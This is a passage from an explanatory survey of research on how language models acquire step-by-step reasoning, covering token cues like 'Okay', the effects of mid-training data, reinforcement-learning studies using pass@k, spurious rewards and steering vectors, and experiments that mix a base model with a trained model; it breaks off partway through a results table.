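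Developers deliberately include reasoning text in mid-training, just as OpenAI chose to give reasoning data more weight in o1-mini's pretraining. Outsiders can study this best in Olmo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute released the model's training data and intermediate versions. According to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026), the mid-training data contains web pages, code, science papers, short question-and-answer texts, mathematical explanations, and long chains of thought from reasoning models such as QwQ and Gemini. About 83% of these synthetic chains begin with the word "Okay."

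### Why steps help when the facts are scattered

A transformer does a fixed amount of serial work per token, so writing out steps lets it do more work before it answers. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives another reason, which is that steps can link facts that rarely appear together in the training text. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but pages about countries rarely describe the capital's climate. A model asked about the climate of France's capital can first write "the capital of France is Paris" and then rely on two connections that are common in its training data.

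Prystawski and colleagues prove that steps help in a simple case. Some variables form a line, each depending on the one before it, and the training data only ever shows two neighbours together. The proof assumes that training finds the model q that minimises

$$R(q) = H(p,q) + H(u,q)$$

where H is the cross-entropy, a measure of how badly q predicts a distribution, p is the distribution of the training data and u treats all possible sequences as equally likely. The first term makes the model fit the data, and the second pulls it towards an even guess. For two neighbours, the best model ends up somewhere between the true probability and an even guess. For two variables that never appear together there is no data to fit, so it guesses evenly.

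In an invented example, A, B and C are each 0 or 1. B copies A with 90% probability, and C copies B with 90% probability. If A is 1, the true probability that C is 1 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the pull towards an even guess has lowered the learned 0.90 to 0.86, the model gets 0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.76 by going through B, but gives 0.50 when asked about C directly. The calculation through B is the same kind of sum over chains as the formula for p(a|x), with the value of B as the chain. More layers wouldn't improve the direct answer, because even the best possible model has no data on A and C together.

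Prystawski and colleagues then trained transformers on synthetic data from networks of 100 variables. Each training text listed the values of some variables, in lines such as "X42=1", and the team tested the models on pairs of related variables that never appeared together in training. Writing out intermediate variables made the models' estimates more accurate, but only when each training text covered a small neighbourhood of the network. Models that chose their own intermediate variables did about as well as models that were given the ideal ones. Models that trained on these local texts and wrote out intermediate steps also needed far less data than models trained on texts that listed every variable.

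The result suggests that no single document has to contain the whole argument, as long as the documents overlap, though the experiment used a network of 100 binary variables rather than real text.

### Which documents influence a worked answer

A model that writes a correct chain of reasoning could still be copying a solution from its training data. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of this in two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 math questions. The math questions asked for two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or the solution of a linear equation.

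The exact way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, train the model again and compare the two models. Nobody can do that 5 million times, so the team used an approximation called an influence function:

$$I(d) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(d)$$

The formula estimates how much f, a measure of how well the model predicts a given answer, would change if document d were given slightly more weight in training. L(d) is the model's loss on d, and H describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters.

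For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. Answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared in the top 500, even when they occurred elsewhere in the 5 million documents. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with other slope questions that used different numbers. For most of these questions, the top 100 or so documents included several that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or in formulas. Code was heavily overrepresented at both ends of the ranking, among the documents that most raised the likelihood of the worked answers and those that most lowered it.

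This looks more like learning a method than retrieving an answer. However, the questions were easy enough for the models to solve reliably, and the calculation leaves out a large part of the network, including the attention parameters. Ruis and colleagues checked the calculation on a smaller scale by removing the most influential documents from a fine-tuning set and training again. Accuracy fell much more than when they removed the same number at random, but they couldn't run this check for pretraining.

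### Two tokens at the start of an answer

Wang and colleagues changed the training data and retrained after noticing that Olmo-3-7B's accuracy varied with how it began its answers. Their prompt ends with an instruction that has no final period, and the base model often supplies one. If it then starts a new line, it tends to write "Answer" or "Problem", and it solves only 25% of the MATH-500 problems it begins this way. If it leaves a blank line instead, it nearly always continues with "Okay", and solves 72%. On 340 problems where the model used a blank line in some attempts and not in others, the attempts with the blank line were correct 47 percentage points more often, so problem difficulty alone doesn't explain the difference.

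The team treats the opening c and the rest of the response y separately:

$$p(c, y \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c)$$

A model can be good at continuing from a particular opening and still rarely write it. To measure only how well a model continues, the researchers supplied the opening themselves, which is called prefilling. They use the term "token cue" for an opening of one or two tokens that changes what the model writes next. To find one, they took the 20 openings that the base model was most likely to write, sampled 16 continuations of each on 30 training problems, and chose the opening whose final answers agreed with each other most. This method doesn't require knowing the correct answers. For Olmo-3-7B, it selected a period and a blank line, followed by "Okay".

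The table compares the base model without a cue, the same model with the cue, and a version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model:

| Accuracy on one attempt | No cue | With cue | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B, GSM8K | 45.1% | 85.9% | 60.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B, AMC 2023 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% |
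| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 72.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 10.1% | 30.0% | 26.6% |

The cue for Qwen3-14B is "Alright" followed by a comma. The cue adds no mathematics and no instruction to reason. But the match on MATH-500 doesn't hold on every test. On AIME, the hardest test in the table, the cue recovers only about half of Olmo-3-7B's gain from reinforcement learning.

Part of the improvement comes from keeping the base model from answering before it has worked through the problem. In one problem, 834 students, two-thirds of a school, take music, and the task is to find the total number of students. After a new line and "Answer", the model immediately gave 1002. After "Okay", it wrote 335 tokens and reached the correct answer, 1251. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved 94.0% of MATH-500 at least once without the cue and 95.4% with it. The model could already solve nearly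 all of the problems, but on a single attempt it often answered without working through them.

Responses with the cue were also longer, averaging 6,700 tokens instead of 4,800, but length can't fully explain the higher accuracy. Some other openings produced responses twice as long as those with the cue, yet scored below the base model without a cue. When the researchers cut all responses off at the same length, the cue gave higher accuracy at every limit from 1,000 tokens up. The cue also made self-checking more common. Phrases such as "let me double-check" appeared in 97% of responses that began with "Okay" and 5% of those that began with "To". An automatic search for better openings, with access to correct answers, found "Let's analyze the problem carefully", which raised accuracy to 67%, less than "Okay" did.

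### What reinforcement learning does to the opening

Reinforcement learning makes the cue more common. Over 300 steps of GRPO on MATH problems, the probability of opening with the cue rose from 0.14 to 0.65 for Olmo-3-7B and from 0.04 to 0.58 for Qwen3-14B. Wang and colleagues also found that, after identical text, the next-token probabilities of the base and trained models differed most at the first two positions and much less after that.

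The researchers then had one model begin a response and the other finish it:

| Written by: opening | Written by: the rest | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | Trained model | 43.7% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 75.1% |
| Trained model | Base model | 77.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement on this test therefore depends on how the response begins. The team got a similar gain without reinforcement learning by editing one matrix in the last layer so that the base model usually wrote the cue itself. When they supplied the cue throughout GRPO training, the model started at an accuracy that ordinary training took about 100 steps to reach, and further training added little.

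The habit can also be tied to one prompt. After reinforcement learning, a larger model, Olmo-3-32B, solved 89.7% of MATH-500 with the prompt used in its training, but only 54.3% with a different prompt. Adding the cue to the second prompt raised that score to 92.4%. Reinforcement learning had taught the model to start well after the training prompt, but this didn't carry over to the other one.

### Replacing "okay" with "chicken"

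If "Okay" works because it opens so many chains in the training data, another word in its place should work too. To test this, Wang and colleagues started from Olmo-3-7B at the end of pretraining and ran mid-training three times, on 10 billion tokens each. The first run used the original text. For the second, they replaced the word "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. For the third, they also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," in a set of short question-and-answer texts. They kept everything else the same, including the order of the documents.

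| Accuracy on MATH-500 | Original text | "Okay" became "chicken" | "Okay" also introduces questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Blank line and "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| Blank line and "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |

The model trained on the original text was given the opening "Chicken" and the expression ab + 5b + 2a + 10 to factor, and it made up a problem about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the text with the replacement wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved it. It still used the word normally elsewhere, for example in describing a chicken as a bird. In the third run, the model responded to "Okay" by writing a new question instead of solving the one it had.

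Accuracy is low in all three runs because they cover only a tenth of the usual mid-training. When the team repeated the replacement with the full 100 billion tokens, "Chicken" reached 76.9%, compared with 18.2% for the unedited model at the same stage.

But some of the association predates mid-training. "Okay" already improved accuracy at the end of pretraining, and it still worked when the mid-training data no longer contained it. "Hmm" opens only 13 of 148,607 synthetic chains, yet with the original text it worked about as well as "Okay". At the end of pretraining, the model's most likely continuation of "Hmm" was "I'm not sure what". People write such words when they think aloud, and the model had probably learned this from ordinary text. The third run shows that a strong new association can override the old one.

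These experiments also leave the reasoning chains in the training data. They show that mid-training determines which words lead the model to start a chain, but they don't test how well the model would reason if the chains were removed from the data.

The researchers also replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the mid-training text, then tried each phrase as an instruction in the prompt, without supplying any part of the response. Scores on MATH-500 rose from 6.4% to 16.5% with "Think duck duck goose" and from 12.2% to 14.9% with "Think step by step". The nonsense phrase now worked about as well as the real instruction, although neither worked very well. This may explain why Kojima and colleagues' "Let's think step by step" was so effective in 2022. A model doesn't have to understand such a sentence as advice if similar words often come before worked solutions in its training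 text.

### Where the cue stops working

The cue raises accuracy only if it comes early. Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the start of different paragraphs of Olmo-3-7B's responses. Accuracy was 69 to 71% when the word opened the first or second paragraph, but only 23 to 30% when it opened the third to sixth, below the 38% without a cue. To see what changed inside the model, they compared its internal state with its states when processing different kinds of training document. "Okay" always made the state more similar to those for synthetic chains. The similarity lasted for at least 128 tokens after an early insertion, but soon faded after one in the third paragraph or later, by which point the model was usually already producing some other kind of text.

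The text just before the cue also matters. The team repeated the experiment with SmolLM3-3B, a small open model whose training chains begin with a marker that opens the reasoning. After "Okay" had come to introduce questions, it gave 2.4% following a blank line but still 25.0% following the marker.

None of the tested openings worked on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. With the standard prompt, 94% of its responses contained no answer that the grading program could find. With four worked examples in the prompt, it solved 18.7% of the problems, and adding any of the openings lowered that figure. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had trained on a lot of mathematical text and already wrote solutions unprompted, gained only two or three points. The large effects in Olmo and SmolLM3 may be partly due to the uniform openings of their synthetic chains.

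The comparison with reinforcement learning also covers only models trained like R1-Zero, without a fine-tuning stage. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and Olmo-3-7B-Think, which went through several later stages, solved 92.1% and 96.5% of MATH-500 without a cue. Adding the cue raised the first score by 1.6 points and lowered the second by 0.1. Fine-tuning had already taught both models to start their answers properly, and it may also have taught them things that no opening could get the base model to do.

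### How much reasoning text, and at which stage

A small share of synthetic chains can have a large effect. In Wang and colleagues' version of SmolLM3-3B's last training stage, these chains made up only 0.55% of the tokens, about 11 million out of 2 billion. When the researchers raised the share to 10% and kept the total the same, accuracy with "Okay" rose from 19.3% to 25.1%. That is a modest gain for 18 times as much reasoning text, although many responses reached the length limit, which may have lowered the scores.

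Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, studied the amount under much tighter control. They trained models of 100 million parameters from scratch on synthetic word problems, so they knew everything in the training data. A program generated each problem as a network of quantities and turned it into a story, such as one about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The number of arithmetic operations set the difficulty. An answer counted as correct only if every step was also right.

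In one experiment, the pretraining data included problems of 2 to 20 operations set in one kind of story, but only two-operation problems set in another. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then used both kinds equally, at all levels of difficulty. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model didn't learn to solve its harder problems. At 1%, it learned to solve those with up to 20 operations. The model therefore needed some pretraining examples of the second kind, though they could be far simpler than the problems it later solved. Without them, it apparently had almost no successes for reinforcement learning to reward.

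Reinforcement learning also had to use problems of the right difficulty. After pretraining on problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning on the same range raised pass@1 but not pass@128. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42%. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing questions that the model usually fails but sometimes gets right when given many attempts.

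They also compared mid-training with reinforcement learning using equal amounts of computation. By their formula, one question in reinforcement learning takes as much computation as about 20,000 tokens of mid-training. Both stages used problems of 11 to 14 operations. For new problems in that range, pass@1 was highest when 80% of the computation went to mid-training. For problems of 15 to 20 operations, a shorter period of mid-training worked better, with most of the computation going to reinforcement learning afterward. Combining the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on these harder problems.

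These percentages come from tiny models trained only on arithmetic stories, so there is no reason to expect a threshold of exactly 1% for a model trained on the web. Work on larger models points the same way, though. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Zengzhi Wang and others that, after mid-training on structured reasoning data, Llama models respond to reinforcement learning about as well as stronger Qwen models. That fits the failure to find a cue for Llama-3.1-8B. They also cite Akter and colleagues, who argue for "frontloading", or adding reasoning data early so that later stages can build on it. The small-model results partly support this, since reinforcement learning couldn't make up for examples missing from pretraining. It remains unclear from these experiments whether long chains of thought belong in pretraining too, because the early examples that mattered had only two operations.

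### Rewarding a chain for predicting ordinary text

Questions with checkable answers are scarce, which limits reinforcement learning. Two methods from 2025 get around this by checking the model's predictions against ordinary text. The model writes a chain of thought before predicting the next token, and training rewards chains that improve the prediction.

Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), from Dong and colleagues at Microsoft Research and two Chinese universities, gives the model a reward of 1 if its guess matches the real continuation and 0 if it doesn't. If the text so far is "Electric force grows with charge" and the next word is "size", a chain of reasoning that ends in "size" earns the reward. The model writes eight chains at each position, and GRPO compares them. Most tokens are easy to predict, so a small model first selects the positions where the next token is uncertain.

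The team applied this to OmniMATH's solutions, starting from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from R1's chains. At the hardest positions, that model predicted 20.4% of tokens correctly without a chain, and only 1.4% when it reasoned first. After RPT, it predicted 23.8% with a chain. That is about three points better than the original model without a chain, a small gain for so much extra text per token, but RPT also raised accuracy on ordinary problems from 51.2% to 56.3% on 200 test questions. After further reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the original model reached 52.7% and the RPT model reached 58.3%.

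Text that helps a base model can evidently harm a model that has already learned to reason. In this experiment's control, ordinary next-token training on the same solutions lowered accuracy from 51.2% to 10.7%, and reinforcement learning afterwards raised it only to 13.0%. The most likely cause is that competition solutions are short and polished, so training the model to imitate them stopped it from producing long chains of reasoning.

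Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use a finer reward and start from base models. Their reward for a chain c at position t is

$$r(c) = \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where x_t is the real next token and x_{<t} is the text before it. The first term uses the current model with the chain. The second uses a slowly updated copy of the model without a chain. If the copy gives the real token a probability of 0.10 and the chain raises this to 0.25, the reward is log 2.5, or about 0.92. A chain that lowers it to 0.05 gets −0.69. RPT would give both chains 0 if their guesses were wrong, even though one of them helped.

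RLP subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, as GRPO does, then multiplies the result by G/(G − 1), where G is the group size, to undo the slight shrinking of the gradient that the subtraction causes. It trains the model only on the chain's tokens and uses the real next token only to score the chain.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared RLP with continued next-token training on the same billion tokens, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They then gave all the models identical fine-tuning and reinforcement learning:

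| | Original base model | Continued next-token training | RLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 48.5% | 57.5% | 58.5% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50.1% | 42.0% | 56.1% |
| MATH-500 after later training | 61.9% | 62.7% | 64.3% |
| MMLU after later training | 58.4% | 59.0% | 61.5% |

The paper reports an average advantage of 17% over continued training, measured before the later stages. Much of this advantage comes from knowledge and science tests such as MMLU, where continued training made the model worse. The two methods were close in mathematics.

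Writing chains makes RLP use much more computation per token of training text, so the team also compared it with continued training at equal computation. Continued training averaged 38.0% with 6 billion tokens of reasoning data, while RLP averaged 43.4% with 170 million. RLP did nearly as well when trained on question-and-answer pairs from web pages, averaging 42.1%, so it doesn't depend on text written to teach reasoning. It also outperformed RPT at equal computation, averaging 42.9% to RPT's 35.7%, again starting from the small base model.

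With Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, a larger model from NVIDIA, RLP raised the average from 42.8% to 61.3%, but after identical later training the lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8. RLP had probably taught the base model to write out its reasoning before answering, which the later stages would have taught it anyway. A two-token cue can produce a similar jump in a base model without any training, so scores from before fine-tuning are not a reliable measure of how much a pretraining method adds.

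## Separating what examples supplied from what reward added

Since 2025 researchers have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new reasoning or makes it more likely to use what it learned from text. On some tests, a two-token cue raises a base model's score about as much as reinforcement learning does, so a higher score after training with rewards doesn't prove that the model learned anything new from them. R1-Zero didn't settle the question, because DeepSeek started from a pretrained model.

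### What each view predicts

On one view, reinforcement learning teaches the model new reasoning. The model occasionally hits on an approach it didn't have before, the reward strengthens it, and the model builds on it until it can solve problems it couldn't solve before. On the other view, the base model already writes correct chains of reasoning, but rarely, and the reward makes them common.

Both views predict a higher pass@1, so the usual benchmark score can't decide between them. They differ when each model gets many attempts:

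| | pass@1 | pass@k at large k |
|---|---|---|
| Reward teaches new reasoning | Rises | Rises |
| Reward makes existing chains likelier | Rises | Stays the same or falls |

On the second view, pass@k can fall because training removes some less common approaches, including a few that were the model's only way of solving a particular problem.

The test is less conclusive than the table suggests, because a base model gives almost any text some probability. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 23% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the success rate to one in 100, that chance rises to 92%, even though training only made the model more likely to produce a chain of reasoning it could already produce. When a paper reports that a base model "never" solves a problem, it means the model didn't solve it in the samples the researchers drew.

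### Base models with hundreds of attempts

The best-known evidence for the second view comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. In mathematics, reinforcement learning was applied to Qwen2.5 and Llama base models without fine-tuning them first. Both versions got the same prompt, without worked examples.

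The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, another set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Success rates on individual problems show how both can happen. After training, more problems had success rates near 100% and fewer had rates of 10 or 20%, but more also had a rate of zero. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

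Yue and colleagues tried several ways to remove the effect. Six reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results. Sampling 32 responses per question during training instead of eight helped slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. They also made the trained model's sampling more random, to match the variety of the base model's output, but this didn't close the gap.

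They also used perplexity to check whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. Perplexity is low when a model gives the tokens of a text high probability on average. On two AIME problems, the base model's perplexity was as low for the trained model's responses as for its own more typical responses. But an average can hide a few unusual choices. For example, if the base model gave 960 tokens of a 1,000-token response a probability of 0.99 and the other 40 a probability of 0.1, the perplexity would be only 1.11, close to the minimum of 1, even though the base model would seldom choose any given one of those 40 tokens.

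*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. It examines 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. With 64 samples per problem, the base model solved all 29. The paper attributes most of the gain from short training to formatting, but finds a modest real improvement in reasoning with longer training.

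### Whether the base models were guessing

A model given hundreds of attempts may reach a correct answer by luck, and on AIME it can do much better than random guessing if it rules out most of the possible answers. This objection weakens the second view most, because base models give more varied answers and so have more chances to guess correctly.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains for the hardest problems, those a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. Each model had 25 such problems on GSM8K. The base model produced at least one correct chain for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23. On AIME, the base model produced a correct chain for five of six problems, excluding a seventh that was unclear, and the trained model for four of six.

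The AIME sample is too small to show how much guessing inflates the scores. The programming results are stronger evidence because a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess, and the base models overtook the trained ones there too. Guessing probably exaggerates the effect in mathematics, but it can't be the whole explanation.

### Checking and backtracking

If reinforcement learning depends on what a model already does, two base models that behave differently should respond differently to the same training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

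Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B were each trained for 250 steps with PPO. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. Even before training, Qwen's reasoning had included checks, such as noting that a product was too high, and changes of approach. Training made both more common. Llama rarely checked its work or changed its approach.

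The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on Countdown chains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to show particular habits, and repeated the reinforcement learning. With examples of backtracking, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. It did just as well when every example ended in a wrong answer. With chains of the same length filled with placeholder text, it scored only 30 to 35%, so the benefit didn't come from writing more tokens.

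Examples with wrong answers can't have taught Llama which answers were right. They gave it the habit of checking and starting again, and it then learned from the reward to use that habit successfully. Reinforcement learning also selected among the habits in the examples. When the examples showed four at once, it strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened working backwards from the target and setting intermediate goals.

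This evidence comes from one game and two small models, but Gandhi and colleagues got a similar result with a less specific source of examples. After further pretraining on mathematical web pages chosen and adapted to show more of these habits, Llama again improved as much as Qwen.

### Rewards decided by a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the correct reward with ones that carry little or no information about the right answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and measured the gain on MATH-500, where it had started at 49.4%:

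| The model gets a reward when | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The answer is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| It matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| The response has an answer in the required format | 13.8 |

In the 2026 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to GRPO's clipping, which treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. Random rewards give good and bad chains the same advantage on average, so the updates should otherwise cancel out. If a token has a probability of 0.90 and ε is 0.2, clipping removes the incentive to lower it below 0.72. The matching upper limit is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. Random rewards can therefore make likely tokens even more likely, which strengthens whatever the model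 already tends to do.

One such habit was writing Python code in the chain, although the model couldn't run it. Before training, 65% of its answers on MATH-500 contained code. It was right in 60.9% of those and in 28.0% of the others. After training, over 90% of its answers contained code. If only the share had changed, rising to 90%, the score would have been 0.9 × 60.9 + 0.1 × 28.0 = 57.6%. That accounts for only about eight of the 21.4 points gained, so the model must also have improved in some other way.

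Memorised problems may explain part of the rest. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes a test from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) in which models saw the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remainder for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The study also tested random and inverted rewards, but only correct rewards gave stable gains on problems Qwen couldn't have seen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) goes further and argues that spurious rewards make Qwen2.5 switch from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

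Other results fit neither explanation well. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes experiments in which random rewards didn't consistently help and sometimes did harm. *Checking the Checkers* also describes work that finds the clipping effect too weak to matter and reports gains in models other than Qwen. The review treats the question as open because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

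*Probe with Participation Trophies* describes an October 2026 experiment that replaced even the problems with strings of random tokens and trained an OLMo-2 model on them with random rewards. When the prompt still told the model to solve a math problem and show its reasoning, accuracy on real problems it hadn't trained on rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The outcome was very different when the prompt contained only the random tokens. Neither the tokens nor the rewards contained any mathematics, so the improvement must have come from what the model had already learned, which the instruction brought out.

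These results give strong reason not to read a large gain as new reasoning, but they don't show that correct rewards work the same way. In the original experiments, Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. On the 2025 AIME, which was newer than all the models' training data, the correct reward had a clear advantage even for Qwen.

A less extreme experiment also suggests that the model supplies much of the material. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, used correct rewards but updated the model only on its wrong responses, making those less likely. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from R1's chains. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 28.8% to 35.0%, compared with 36.4% when they used both right and wrong responses. Training never directly raised the probability of a correct chain, so the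 probability it took from wrong chains must have gone to alternatives the model already had.

### Steering a base model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to reproduce the trained model's ability by steering the base model. They used the trained model's internal activity to sort the sentences in its chains of thought into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result. For each type, they learned a steering vector, a direction added to the base model's internal activity to produce that kind of step.

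The base model then wrote the solution. Wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, the trained model's internal state determined which vector to apply. The table gives results for two models built from Qwen2.5-32B, one trained only with reinforcement learning and one fine-tuned on R1's chains:

| Accuracy on MATH-500 | Base model | Steered base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
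| Reinforcement learning only | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |
| Fine-tuning on R1's chains | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% |

For four models trained with reinforcement learning, steering recovered about 76% of the gain across three tests while changing only 5 to 12% of the tokens. For four models fine-tuned on R1's chains, it recovered 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while learning from another model's chains also changes the steps themselves.

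The base model didn't supply the knowledge of when to take each step, which is a large part of solving a problem. Applying a randomly chosen vector at the same positions lowered the recovery to between 20 and 28%. The vectors were also learned from the trained model's next tokens, so they may contain some of what reinforcement learning added. But a dozen or so vectors can't hold the solutions to thousands of problems, so most of the calculation must still come from the base model. The low figure for fine-tuned models is harder to interpret, since it could also mean the method failed to find suitable vectors.

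### Longer training and harder problems

Supporters of the first view reply that most of these experiments stopped too early or used problems that were too familiar. NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) tested whether they had stopped too early by training for many more steps. According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, this could expand what models were able to solve, but after thousands of steps the gains shrank and performance sometimes began to fall.

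ProRL's successor, BroRL, samples more responses for each question. This makes a rare correct response more likely to appear, though it can't help with problems the model has no chance of solving. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of eight responses has an 8% chance of including a correct one, while a group of 512 has a 99% chance.

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with a trillion parameters. Early in training, pass@1,024 and pass@1 rose together. Then pass@1,024 levelled off while pass@1 kept rising. They describe this as discovery followed by sharpening, so each view is right about a different part of the run. Comparing only later versions of the model would have missed the discovery period.

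Scale mattered too. After 3,600 steps, the trillion-parameter model scored 89.1% on the 2024 AIME, while a model about a tenth of its size reached 71.7% after 5,200 steps. But Tang and colleagues describe the early discoveries as abilities dormant since pretraining, and they write that reinforcement learning can't invent a mathematical concept or proof technique that is missing from the pretraining data. Their result is therefore clearer evidence that reinforcement learning widens the range of problems a model can solve than evidence that it produces reasoning with no source in that data.

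Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, added examples where the reward gives no signal. They first sampled 256 responses per problem to find the limits of what a model could solve. They picked ten problems it rarely solved and ten just too hard for it, and fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to these. Then they ran GRPO on a wider set of problems. They repeated this process three times, measuring the model's limits again each round.

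Cai and colleagues combined worked examples with reward. Averaged over five models and three tests, this raised pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Training can therefore widen the range of problems a model can solve, but here it took worked examples to start that growth. As in the work of Gandhi and colleagues, examples made a useful kind of chain possible and reward made it reliable.

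The small-model experiment by Charlie Zhang and colleagues is still the clearest case of reward alone extending what a model can do. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 on problems of 15 to 20 operations that the base model almost never solved. Since every step had to be right, lucky guesses can't explain the result.

They argue that the two sides have mostly been testing different problems. Standard mathematics and programming tests resemble what base models have trained on, so a base model can find a solution if it gets extra attempts. On unfamiliar problems just past the base model's limit, reinforcement learning can teach the model to combine known steps into longer solutions than any in the training data. Whether to call that new reasoning is partly a matter of definition, since the model learned the individual steps from examples and learned to put 20 of them together from the reward.

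### Borrowing 4% of the trained model's tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested several of these explanations on the same pair of models in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, after removing any that duplicated problems from the 2022 and 2023 AIME. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

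The trained model wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model, and its responses were twice as long. Its responses to the same problem also began more alike, with an average of 3.2 different openings among 16 responses, compared with 15.6 for the base model.

Siyu Zhang and colleagues first tried to match the trained model's gain without training, by making the base model's likely responses even more likely. Their method, power sampling, aims to draw each complete response in proportion to the fourth power of its probability. If two responses have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the first would appear about 84% of the time. Power sampling raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, still far below the trained model's 84.4%, and brought no consistent gain on AIME.

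That result rules out only the crudest version of the second view. A model's most likely chains of reasoning aren't always correct, and the reward provides information about which ones are. The test was also limited because 22.4% of the AIME responses reached no final answer with power sampling, up from 12.2% with ordinary sampling.

Next, the researchers combined the two models within each response. At every position, a program compared each model's most probable token. If the two differed, it used the trained model's token. Otherwise, the base model sampled the next token as usual. The program used the trained model's token at about 4% of positions, which raised pass@1 to 18.4% and recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

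A few tokens can have a large effect because each one becomes part of the input for everything that follows. The base model wrote 96% of the text in the combined responses, yet they averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and far above the base model's 3,248.

Every combined response began with "Alright", so some of the gain might have come from the opening alone. The researchers separated the two contributions by forcing only that word:

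| What the program changed | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| First word is "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
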